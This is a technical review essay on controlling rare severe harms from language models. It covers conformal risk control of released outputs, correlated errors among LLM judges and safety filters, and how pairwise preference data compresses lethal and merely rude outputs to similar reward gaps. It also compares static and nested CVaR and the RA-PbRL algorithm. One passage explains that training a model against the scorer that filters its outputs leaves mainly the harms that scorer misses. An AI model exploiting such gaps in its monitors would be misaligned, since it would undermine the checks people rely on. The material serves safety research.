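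The experiment used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify in place of human raters and a deliberately biased version of it as the automated scorer. It therefore tests the statistics, not whether the released text would satisfy human judges. The toxicity was also not rare. Chen and colleagues chose the limits by looking at the CVaR that remained after they discarded the most toxic responses. It was about 0.36 with the worst 10% removed and 0.14 with the worst 20% removed, so meeting limits in this range requires filtering out a substantial share of responses.

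### How far the guarantee reaches

Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem proves it only as the calibration set grows to infinity. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the method with just 200 calibration examples. It should have kept risk within the limit in at least 90% of trials, but did so in about 84% on each of three tasks.

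An earlier method, *quantile risk control*, is valid for samples of any size but very conservative. The method places an upper bound on every quantile of the loss at once, then computes CVaR or another measure from those bounds, as *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) explains. The simplest version shifts each quantile level by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, which is about 0.087 for 200 examples at 90% confidence. It must therefore treat the highest 8.7% of losses as the worst possible. If losses range from 0 to 1, the bound on the CVaR of the worst tenth is about 0.87 even when every calibration example has zero loss.

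Shi and colleagues get a tighter bound from a counting argument. The calibration losses divide the scale into bins. If new losses come from the same distribution, every way of dividing them among the bins is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. For example, calibration losses of 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1 create three bins. Two new losses can be divided among these bins in six ways, and in three of those neither exceeds 0.4, so there is a 50% chance that the worse of the two is at most 0.4. The full method does this calculation for hundreds of losses, treats each new loss as if it were at the top of its bin, and finds a bound that holds with the desired confidence.

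With 200 calibration examples, the new method kept the CVaR of the worst fifth within its limit in 92% to 96% of trials. It also reduced the average gap to the limit by up to 79% compared with the older finite-sample methods. The tasks were outlining polyps in medical images, labelling objects in photographs, and labelling emotions in Reddit comments. Shi and colleagues did not test it on chat responses.

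All these methods need future prompts to resemble the calibration set. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds for average error on one dataset and applied them to another. In the 16 transfers where the model's unfiltered error already exceeded the target, the error among released answers still exceeded it in 14. A monitor that kept receiving the correct answers avoided these failures only because it certified none of the 16. Some methods adjust the threshold as new data arrive, but Khosravi (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, objects that they usually bound only a long-run average. He proposes a certificate that holds at every point during one organisation's use of a model.

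Pooling prompts can hide a badly served group in checks outside training, just as it can in training. A separate guarantee for each group is hard to get. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of input are generally impossible with finite data.

A calibration set can also miss a rare disaster, as HC-RLHF's held-out test can. The pharmacists' test of the filter avoids this because someone deliberately supplies harmful examples. The case for layers is therefore stronger for filters tested on known dangers than for thresholds calibrated on ordinary traffic.

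### What a filter inherits from the model

Defenders of better training reply that a filter can only work with what the model gives it. Kotte shows how much it must withhold. Let $\mu$ be the model's average error on a scale from 0 to 1, $L$ the highest average error allowed among released answers, and $p$ the share released. Withheld answers have an error of at most 1, so $\mu \le Lp + (1-p)$, which gives

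$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu - L}{1 - L}.$$

In a task of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 0.24. Any filter would have to withhold at least 15.6% of the model's answers to bring the average error of the released answers down to 0.10. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

If one response in 10,000 is disastrous, a perfect filter would withhold only about that one. Real filters also block good answers. If the pharmacists' filter wrongly stops 1% of safe responses, it blocks about 100 of them for every dangerous one it catches. A model that made the dangerous mistake less often would not reduce that number of blocked safe responses unless the developer could also relax the filter.

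Resampling is also much less safe than refusing on the hardest prompts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computing power doesn't help a system distinguish a wrong answer that passes an imperfect check from a right one. Suppose a model gets a particular prompt wrong 99% of the time, and the check passes 5% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. A system that refuses if its first answer fails the check gives a wrong answer about 5% of the time, while one that retries until an answer passes gives a wrong answer 84% of the time.

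A better model should fail less often, but the rate of failures that get past the filter may fall by a smaller proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. If a new model fails a tenth as often but the filter misses 5% of its failures instead of 1%, the rate of released failures halves. The finding concerns wrong answers in general and may not apply to severe harm.

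### Layers that fail together

The one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai note that if all ten always fail on the same cases, the chance of an accident is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. They compared seven training-based safety techniques and judged that RLHF, its variant with AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels share almost all their failure modes. For example, all three could fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. They call the comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiment. It still supports adding protection outside training, which they did not include in the comparison but consider promising because it works differently.

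Checks outside training can share blind spots too, especially when language models perform them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. Together, the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the effective number of independent measurements among $k$ equally correlated ones, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, gives the same figure. At this correlation, the effective number never exceeds about 4.8, however many judges one adds.

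For rare harm, even a modest correlation is costly. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.21, both miss

$$0.01^2 + 0.21 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0022,$$

or about one in 460. The second filter then reduces the number of misses by a factor of about 5 instead of 100.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Changing the type of judge does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two kinds of automated judge, and small gains from using them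 in sequence. A layer that isn't a learned judge may be more independent. For example, a fixed maximum dose in pharmacy software isn't subject to a language model's errors, though it would miss a normal dose that is dangerous for one patient.

### Training a model for its release rule

A developer can train on the tail and then calibrate a release rule. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Conformal Risk Training*. They split each training batch in half, set the threshold on one half as calibration would, and measure the model's performance at that threshold on the other. The model then learns to perform well under the rule that will later restrict it. After training, they calibrate again on fresh data, so the guarantee holds whether or not the training worked.

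They first tried this on images of bowel polyps, with a limit on the average share of polyp pixels that the model missed. Calibration alone met a limit of 1%, but the system flagged up to 80% of healthy pixels, which would make it nearly useless to a doctor. Training with the threshold in place reduced these false alarms by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit, and still met the limit.

In another experiment, which limited the CVaR of financial losses from running a large battery, the combined method improved average performance by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibration alone. Fine-tuning for performance without considering the release rule brought no such improvement. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) takes a related approach to text by calibrating the distribution from which the model samples, instead of cutting claims out of finished answers.

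Training can also make a filter less effective. If a developer trains a model to get low scores from the same automatic scorer that filters its outputs, harmful outputs that the scorer detects become rarer, and those that remain are mostly ones it misses. The filter's old test results would then overstate its protection. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model changes. A developer can also keep one scorer out of training and use it only to filter outputs.

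## What comparisons can say about how bad an outcome is

Tail objectives, corrected averages and cost limits all need a measure of how bad an outcome is. In RLHF, that measure usually comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. These choices show which output people prefer but contain much less information about how strongly they prefer it, especially when the harm is severe and rare.

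### Rude answers and lethal ones

Suppose raters choose the safe output over a harmful one with probability $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits their choices is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At 95% the gap is ln 19, about 2.9, and at 99% it is ln 99, about 4.6. If one pair of outputs contains a polite answer and a rude one, another contains a correct drug dose and a lethal one, and raters pick the better output 99% of the time in both, the model learns a gap of 4.6 for both. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point with an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice, since people would choose the corrected version of either almost every time.

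Raters' mistakes limit the reward gap a model learns between two outputs. If raters click at random on 2% of pairs and otherwise always choose correctly, they choose the safe output 99% of the time however bad the other one is, so the gap measures how attentive they are. If they never made mistakes, the best-fitting gap would be infinite however bad the other output was, and the gap the model learned would depend on when training stopped.

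Comparing bad outputs with each other can show which are worse. Suppose one prompt has a safe, a rude and a lethal response, and raters agree 99% of the time on each of the three pairs. The best-fitting rewards put the rude response 3.9 points below the safe one and the lethal response 3.9 points below the rude one. The lethal response is twice as far below the safe one as the rude response is because it ranks one place lower. Adding a fourth response of intermediate severity would widen the gap between the safe and lethal responses, even though the lethal response would be no more harmful.

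### The two policies with a learned reward

Policy A earns 1.00 in every episode, and policy B earns 1.02 except in one episode in 10,000, when a disaster scores −100. Suppose a reward model gets the ordinary scores right but learns the disaster's score from comparisons with ordinary outputs. The table shows how the learned score affects the choice between the policies.

| Source of the disaster's score | Gap below an ordinary episode | B's mean | CVaR prefers A when α is below |
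|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 101 | 1.010 | 0.505 |
| Last of three, 99% agreement | 7.8 | 1.019 | 0.039 |
| Raters choose the safe output 99% of the time | 4.6 | 1.020 | 0.023 |
| Raters choose the safe output 95% of the time | 2.9 | 1.020 | 0.015 |

With a gap of 4.6, the learned average is higher for B, and it would be even if the disaster happened once in 240 episodes. It would also be higher for B if the disaster's true score were −1,000, although the correct average would then be higher for A.

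CVaR hardly helps. The experiments by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used levels of 0.1 or higher, and CVaR would select B at all of those levels. A developer could use an α of 0.01, but would have to know how much the comparisons had shrunk the harm. This flattening therefore weakens the case for tail objectives as well as for the average.

A constraint on how often a harm happens can avoid the problem. It requires labeling each output as harmful or not, but not estimating how harmful it is. A single limit would still treat rude and lethal answers alike, so lethal errors would need their own category and limit. Safe RLHF's cost model doesn't avoid the problem, because it learns its scores through the same logistic function.

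### Why cleaner labels and more of them do not solve it

The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how inconsistent raters' choices are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that perfectly consistent choices reveal the order of the responses by reward. Making labels more consistent can therefore remove the only evidence of how much better one response is than another.

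When the gap is large, there is too little inconsistency to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that an error in the estimated choice probability produces an error in the reward of roughly

$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{p(1-p)}.$$

An error of half a percentage point in the measured preference rate shifts the estimated reward gap between two responses by 0.02 when raters are evenly split, and by about 0.5 when they choose one response 99% of the time. Raters would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons at a gap of 10, and once in 163,000 at a gap of 12. Telling those gaps apart would take tens of thousands of judgements on a single pair, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain one judgement per pair.

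*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* addresses this problem by comparing the model's responses with those of a model of similar quality. The algorithm periodically replaces the model that supplies the second response with the latest trained one. The number of comparisons it needs then grows polynomially with the range of rewards, rather than exponentially as in earlier methods. In principle, a developer could measure a severe harm in a similar way, through a chain of responses each slightly worse than the last. But the algorithm is designed to find the best response, so the responses it compares get better during training, and someone would have to supply the increasingly harmful ones.

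*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lead to a poor model. The paper treats a language model as having a fixed set of strategies for answering questions, and further training as learning when to use each one. For any training method that uses only comparisons, there are utilities for which the method's average utility falls far short of the best achievable average. The ratio of the best average to the method's average can grow with the square root of the number of strategies.

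They illustrate the problem with three questions and three strategies. An uneven strategy comes first on two questions and last on the third, while a steady one comes second on all three. With two points for first place and one for second, the uneven strategy wins by 4 to 3, although the steady one has the higher total utility. The uneven strategy would still win if its last-place answer were lethal, because points depend only on rank. Like the steady strategy, a cautious way of answering may be a little worse than a bold one on most questions and much better on a few.

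In a related experiment, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi had a language model act as the rater and compare pairs of correct answers to 50 reasoning questions. It usually preferred the answer without checks of earlier steps. Such checks are often unnecessary but sometimes catch a mistake. The researchers consider safety training less vulnerable to this problem than training for reasoning.

They also doubt that developers can use raters' inconsistency to measure preference strength. Doing so requires knowing how choice probabilities depend on utility, which nobody can check from the choices alone. If raters follow the usual logistic rule, a 99% preference for the safe output means that its utility is 4.6 points higher than the other output's. If they instead choose each output with probability proportional to its utility, the same preference means that the safe output's utility is 99 times as high.

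The theory of risk-averse learning from comparisons avoids this difficulty by assumption. *RA-PbRL*, by Zhao and colleagues, assumes that the learner knows the rule and that every episode's reward lies between 0 and 1. With the standard logistic rule, the worst possible episode would then win 27% of its comparisons against the best. People would not choose a fatal treatment over a cure that often. A steeper rule would fit their choices better, but the developer would have to know how steep to make it.

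### Two examples in 200,000 outputs

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 outputs. If these come from ordinary use and a harm occurs once in 100,000 outputs, the dataset contains two instances on average. The chance that it contains none is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%.

Even when the two instances are present, scoring them correctly barely lowers the training loss. At a gap of 4.6, the logistic loss on a correctly labelled pair is only 0.01, so raising both gaps to 100 would lower the total loss by 0.02, or two ten-millionths per comparison. If raters mislabel 1% of pairs, the dataset also contains about 1,000 wrong labels, which influence what the model learns far more.

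Standard tests of a reward model would probably miss the failure too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects on later behaviour, and not to read its raw score as an absolute utility. A model that gets both rare harms wrong loses only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. Tests of later behaviour would reveal the problem only if they checked for that harm.

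Developers can collect harmful examples deliberately, as BeaverTails did, but people can only provoke harms that they think of. Overrepresenting harm in a reward model's training data is reasonable because the model needs to learn what a harm looks like, not how often it happens.

The rarity of a harm is only a limited reason to rely on filters instead of training, because the examples that pharmacists write to test a filter can also train a reward model. Human review and restrictions on use have a clearer advantage over training, because they can prevent damage from harms that appear in no dataset.

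### Harm that falls on a minority

Suppose 99% of users slightly prefer a short answer about a painkiller to a longer one with an allergy warning, and the other 1% have the allergy and badly need the warning. If all of them rate the answers by what suits them, the short answer wins 99% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 4.6 points higher. A correct dose gets the same lead over a lethal one if raters choose the correct dose 99% of the time.

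Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information like the allergy, which affects people's choices but is never given to the reward model. In their example, a college-admissions assistant learns from mostly well-off students to leave out information about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

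They prove that ordinary preference learning combines such conflicting choices by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The Borda count of a response $a$ is its average probability of beating a response drawn at random from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of alternatives:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b).$$

With enough data, and if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count. The table shows a case from the proofs where this ranking differs from the ranking by average utility. In the Borda counts, each response ties with itself.

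| Response | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a has the highest average and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, yet the learned reward ranks b first. In this case the method happens to favour the response that gives everyone something. But if the 40% of people who get 0 from a got −1,000 instead, everyone's choices would stay the same, and a would still rank above c.

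A better algorithm can't fix this, because responses with different average utilities can produce the same comparisons. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and a second is worth either 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Raters split evenly in both cases, but the second response has an average utility of 1 in the first case and −1 in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the learned order matches the order of average utility if the variation from hidden context follows the same distribution for every response. A response that seriously harms a few people breaks that condition.

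Zhao and colleagues argue for tail objectives partly because average harmfulness can hide harm to a minority of users. But a reward model combines those users' judgements with everyone else's before CVaR is applied to its scores. The short painkiller answer has a high reward, so it never enters the tail. A tail objective can protect the minority only if the reward model represents their judgements separately.

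### Reward models that learn a range of scores

One way to distinguish them is to predict a distribution of scores for each response, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A response that some raters like and others consider harmful should get a wide distribution. A cautious developer can then judge the response by a low quantile instead of the average.

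They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a reward model trains on both kinds of judgment, the question each rater answered is hidden context. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

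| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, judged by its 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging by the 1% quantile reduced the number of harmful preferences from about 47 pairs with the ordinary model to 25, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The mean-and-variance version improved less, to 20.3%. These results support risk aversion about raters' conflicting judgements of a single response, not about the rewards of different episodes.

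The table also supports labeling harm separately. The model trained only on harmlessness ranked the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs. It was no more accurate than chance on helpfulness, so a developer would need a second model to measure helpfulness, as in Safe RLHF.

The experiment exaggerated the conflict between the two kinds of label. In the original data, the prompts largely revealed which question the raters had answered, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite question. They scored existing responses and did not train a chat model on the new rewards. Their method also detects disagreement rather than severity, so it misses a harm that every rater overlooks. The 1% quantile can miss harm to a group smaller than 1%.

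### Asking people how much worse an output is

Whitfill and Slocum, who proposed asking raters how much they would pay for a response instead of which response they prefer, prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the model a developer wants. For example, one model may do better on a medical question and another on a question of style. A developer who cares most about medicine and one who cares most about style would still choose the same response to each question. Any algorithm trained on those choices would give both developers the same model, so one of them would get a model they didn't want.

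In one test, people also said which of two whole models they preferred, which was practical because the models differed on only three prompts. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% for payments and 51.1% for choices. When pairs were weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% for payments and 52.8% for choices. The model trained on payments did worse on differences of style, so its advantage seems to have come from differences that people valued more.

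The payment method also changes how much influence a disaster has on training. It uses squared error, so missing a gap by 100 points adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of one point each. The logistic loss is almost the same for gaps of 4.6 and 100. But with squared error, one careless entry of a huge amount could distort the model.

This evidence mostly helps defenders of average reward, who need a reward that reflects the strength of people's preferences. It doesn't yet show that the method works for catastrophes. The 25,000 judgements cover about 50,000 responses, and if a harm occurs in one in 100,000 responses, there is a 61% chance that the dataset contains no instance of it. Whitfill and Slocum also found fewer extreme payments than the Bradley-Terry model would imply.

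Payments are less useful for a tail objective that pools prompts. Adding 10 points to every response to a medical prompt leaves all the payments unchanged, because each one measures a difference between responses to the same prompt. Models also keep the same order when ranked by average reward, but the pooled tail may now contain no medical responses.

Comparing responses to different prompts could put the scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that such comparisons also improve label quality, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value. Larger differences make it easier to judge which response is better, but they also make choices more one-sided, which makes the size of the gap harder to infer.

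### Choices between gambles

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether data are good enough for a decision. Every reward function that fits the data must lead to the same decision. Error-free comparisons of single outcomes fail this test for the choice between policies A and B. Scores of −3.6 and −1,000 for the disaster put the outcomes in the same order, but B has the higher average reward with the first score and A has the higher average reward with the second.

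Comparisons between lotteries can show how bad an outcome is. According to Skalse and colleagues, these comparisons determine an episode's total reward except for the zero and unit of the scale. Suppose people would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of the disaster to improve an ordinary episode from 1.00 to 1.02, but would refuse a risk of one in 1,000. If they are maximising their average score, their score for the disaster lies between about −199 and −19. Two such answers narrow the severity to a factor of about ten, even if the disaster never appears in the dataset.

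Answers to lottery questions are useful only if people respond consistently to small probabilities. If raters choose as many people do in Allais's problem, their choices may imply one score for a disaster in one gamble and a different score in another. Consistent answers would help defenders of the average by supplying the utility it needs. Stable violations of expected utility theory would support Buchak's view that attitudes to risk need a separate term. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery questions to future work.

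### Severity ratings and expert labels

A simpler option is to have raters mark how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss on each pair by such a rating. If the model scores the preferred response 3 points below the other, the loss is 3.05 at a rating of 1 and 9.15 at a rating of 3. Mistakes that raters consider important therefore have more influence on training. But if raters choose the safe response 99% of the time and all give the same rating, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 4.6 whatever that rating is, because multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

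*HelpSteer2-Preference* also examines a loss that subtracts the rating from the gap. With a rating of 3, this raises the best-fitting gap to about 7.6, still far below 101. Whitfill and Slocum point out that on a scale from 1 to 5, a 5 is not necessarily worth five times as much as a 1. A severity scale would need anchors, such as the risk of each harm that people would accept for a stated benefit.

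Experts can help when ordinary raters don't recognise the harm. Suppose only 20% of raters notice that a dose is lethal and the rest guess. The correct dose then wins 60% of comparisons, so the learned reward gap is 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for an obviously rude answer. If pharmacists replaced those raters and chose correctly 99% of the time, the gap would rise to 4.6. Their choices would still not show that the error kills people, but the pharmacists could also label it as lethal. That label is enough to filter out such answers or limit them separately. Including the harm in an average reward would also require a score for how bad it is.

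Experts may not have to score many responses. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of numerical judgements to the comparisons keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. The number of judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that experts could, for example, flag especially poor responses, though how to design and calibrate such judgements remains an open question.

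## What changes when feedback covers a whole episode

A chat response is short enough to judge as a whole, but a course of treatment or a drive consists of many decisions. A person who compares two courses of treatment or two drives may report only which went better. Zhao and colleagues call this a one-episode-reward setting and say it is common in healthcare, driving and AI safety.

One-episode feedback describes what the learning algorithm observes, and it limits which risk measures the algorithm can compute. An episode is one-off if the person who suffers a bad result gets no second chance, and this affects whether anyone should want a risk measure at all. Either can occur without the other. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses gets one-episode feedback, but it can lose a million games without lasting harm. A patient whose doctor measures her blood pressure every day provides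 feedback at every step, but she goes through the treatment only once.

### Splitting one total among many steps

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the algorithm receives a reward after every step. When feedback covers a whole episode, the algorithm learns only about total rewards, and many different sets of step rewards add up to the same total. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept a risk measure only if it gives the same value for all sets of step rewards with the same total.

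Suppose 10% of patients develop a complication that lowers their total by 1. One hospital might subtract the whole point on the day of the complication, while another might add 9 points that day for prompt treatment and subtract 10 the next day. Each patient's total is the same under either method, but computing CVaR at 0.1 for each day and adding up the results gives −1 for the first hospital and −10 for the second. An algorithm that receives only totals therefore cannot use this measure.

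A static measure passes this test because it uses nothing except the distribution of totals. A nested measure passes too, although its usual definition includes step rewards. In the second hospital, a patient with the complication has gained 9 and will certainly lose 10, so the nested calculation also gives −1. Rewards already received are fixed amounts at every later step, and adding a fixed amount to all outcomes shifts CVaR by exactly that amount. The calculation can therefore leave them until the end. Zhao and colleagues prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions, and rewrite the nested measure so that it needs only the reward $r(\tau)$ of a whole episode:

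$$V(\tau) = r(\tau) \text{ at the end}, \qquad V(\tau_h) = \Phi_{s'}\big(V(\tau_h, a, s')\big) \text{ before it.}$$

Here $\tau_h$ is everything that has happened up to step $h$, $a$ is the policy's next action, and $\Phi$ applies the risk measure to the situations $s'$ that may follow. The calculation starts from each possible episode's total and works backwards.

This form also covers totals that do not break up into step rewards, such as the result of giving two drugs that help separately and kill in combination. Zhao and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

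$$r(\tau) = \sum_d w_d\, \phi_d(\tau),$$

where the algorithm learns the weights $w_d$ and the developer supplies the features $\phi_d$. One feature could record whether the patient received both drugs. The developer has to think of that combination in advance, because the algorithm can't give weight to a feature that is missing from its list.

### Once at the end or again at every step

If an episode has two steps, and each independently loses 1 point with probability 0.1, the total is −2 in 1% of episodes, −1 in 18% and 0 in 81%. The mean is −0.2.

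Static CVaR at 0.1 takes the worst tenth of whole episodes. These are the 1% that lose twice and another 9% that lose once:

$$\frac{0.01(-2) + 0.09(-1)}{0.1} = -1.1.$$

Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the last step. The worst tenth of outcomes at the second step is a loss of 1, so that step's value is −1, whatever happened before it. The worst tenth at the first step is also a loss of 1, which brings the total to −2. An episode that loses at both steps has this total, and that happens once in 100 episodes.

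The gap between the measures widens as the episode gets longer.

| Measure | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 | −1 |
| Static CVaR at 0.1 | −1.1 | −2.85 |
| Nested CVaR at 0.1 | −2 | −10 |

Only one episode in ten billion loses at all ten steps, but nested CVaR values the policy as if every episode did. A developer can choose a milder level, such as α = 0.5. Nested CVaR for ten steps is then −2, which is less strict than static CVaR at 0.1. But for 100 steps the same α gives −20, which is stricter than static CVaR at 0.1 (about −15.5), so the developer has to retune the level whenever the episode length changes.

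Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the nested measure, which they call iterated CVaR, for uses where catastrophic states are unacceptable. They give the example of an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any moment. A suitable policy keeps the helicopter from crashing no matter when in the flight the failure happens. They consider static CVaR better suited to fields such as finance, where bad results are costly but not fatal, because a policy chosen under it can have a larger chance of reaching a catastrophic state in return for better results overall.

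They also calculate that the nested measure can exaggerate a danger by multiplying the weight of a situation by as much as $1/\alpha^{H-1}$ in an episode of $H$ steps. With six steps and α = 0.1, that is 100,000, so a situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes could count as if it were certain. As α approaches zero, the measure approaches the worst possible total. Policy B from the two-policy example, whose one disaster in 10,000 episodes scores −100, would then be worth −100, even if the disaster happened only once in a billion episodes.

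As in the doctor's case, it also matters when chance events happen. If a single draw at the end decided the total, with the same probabilities, nested CVaR at 0.1 would be −1.1 instead of −2. People who compared completed episodes by their totals would make the same choices in both cases, so the algorithm can't use their comparisons to distinguish the two cases and has to observe the steps.

### Why the policy needs to know the history

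In a variant of this example, the first step still has a 10% chance of losing 1 point, but the second step is now an optional treatment. Whatever happened in the first step, the treatment is equally likely to gain 0.3 points or lose 0.2, so it helps slightly on average. A doctor who wants the highest static CVaR at 0.2 can choose from four plans.

| Plan | Static CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Never treat | −0.5 |
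| Treat only after a loss | −0.475 |
| Treat only if there was no loss | −0.6 |
| Always treat | −0.575 |

The best plan treats only the patients who have already had a loss. These patients make up half of the worst fifth whatever the doctor does next, so raising their average raises CVaR. The other half of the tail comes from patients without a loss, and treating them would fill it with treatment failures. If the two groups look the same by the second step, a policy that considers only a patient's present condition can't carry out this plan. (Nested CVaR at 0.2 values the treatment at −0.2 for both groups and never recommends it.)

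Feedback on a whole episode gives another reason to remember the history, since the total may depend on a combination of earlier events. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the policy choose its action based on everything that has happened so far. The computation this requires grows quickly. In a problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, about 249,000 histories can follow from one starting point. This is easier with language models because each new token, a small piece of text, already depends on all the text before it.

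### How RA-PbRL learns

In each round, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, RA-PbRL, runs two policies for one episode each and observes which episode the judge prefers. It uses these results to maintain two *confidence sets*, which contain every hypothesis about the world that still fits the evidence.

One set covers how the world responds to actions. If the algorithm has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, the set includes all transition probabilities $P$ whose total difference from the observed frequencies $\hat P$ is small enough:

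$$\sum_{s'} \big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2S\,\ln(2KHSA/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ is the number of rounds, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The other set contains the reward functions whose predicted choices on past pairs are close to those of the best-fitting reward function.

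RA-PbRL discards a policy once another policy has a higher value under every combination of rewards and transitions in the sets. It then runs the two remaining policies whose values could differ most, since comparing them should provide the most information. The procedure is the same for static and nested measures except for how it calculates a policy's value.

The confidence sets stay wide relative to the probability of rare harm, even after many visits. With 4 states, 3 actions, 6 steps, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.1, the permitted difference is about 1.15 after 100 visits, when the largest possible difference is 2. After 10,000 visits it is about 0.11. The set then still includes models in which an accident happens more than 5% of the time, although its true rate is 1 in 10,000.

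Zhao and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one's risk-adjusted value over all $K$ rounds. Leaving out logarithms and constants, their upper bound for static CVaR is

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\alpha}\Big(S^2 A H^{3/2} + d\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For nested CVaR, the part that comes from learning how the world responds is

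$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{S A H^{3/2}}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}}.$$

The quantity $w_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state. Another part, which comes from learning the rewards, grows as the rarest feature becomes rarer.

Both bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Zhao and colleagues say that no earlier algorithm had such a guarantee for either measure with one-episode feedback. An earlier method for nested CVaR compared the policy's episodes with randomly chosen reference episodes, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

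Stricter caution requires many more rounds under either bound. Moving α from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the static bound 100 times larger, so the algorithm would need 10,000 times as many rounds to bring the average shortfall back under the same limit. For the nested measure, a state that some policy reaches only once in 10,000 episodes multiplies the bound by another 100. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which no algorithm can avoid this dependence on rare states. Du and colleagues find a similar factor even when the algorithm sees the reward at every step, but show it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}$, which is about 316 for six steps at α = 0.1.

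The guarantees also depend on the assumption that the algorithm already knows how reward gaps translate into choice probabilities.

### Tests in simulation

Zhao and colleagues first tested RA-PbRL on an artificial problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps. They ran 50 trials at each of four levels of α, from 0.05 to 0.40, and compared it with two earlier algorithms, one that maximised the average and one that used nested CVaR. RA-PbRL's regret at first grew in proportion to the number of rounds and then levelled off, as the theory predicts, ending well below that of the other two. Results varied more between trials at stricter levels of α.

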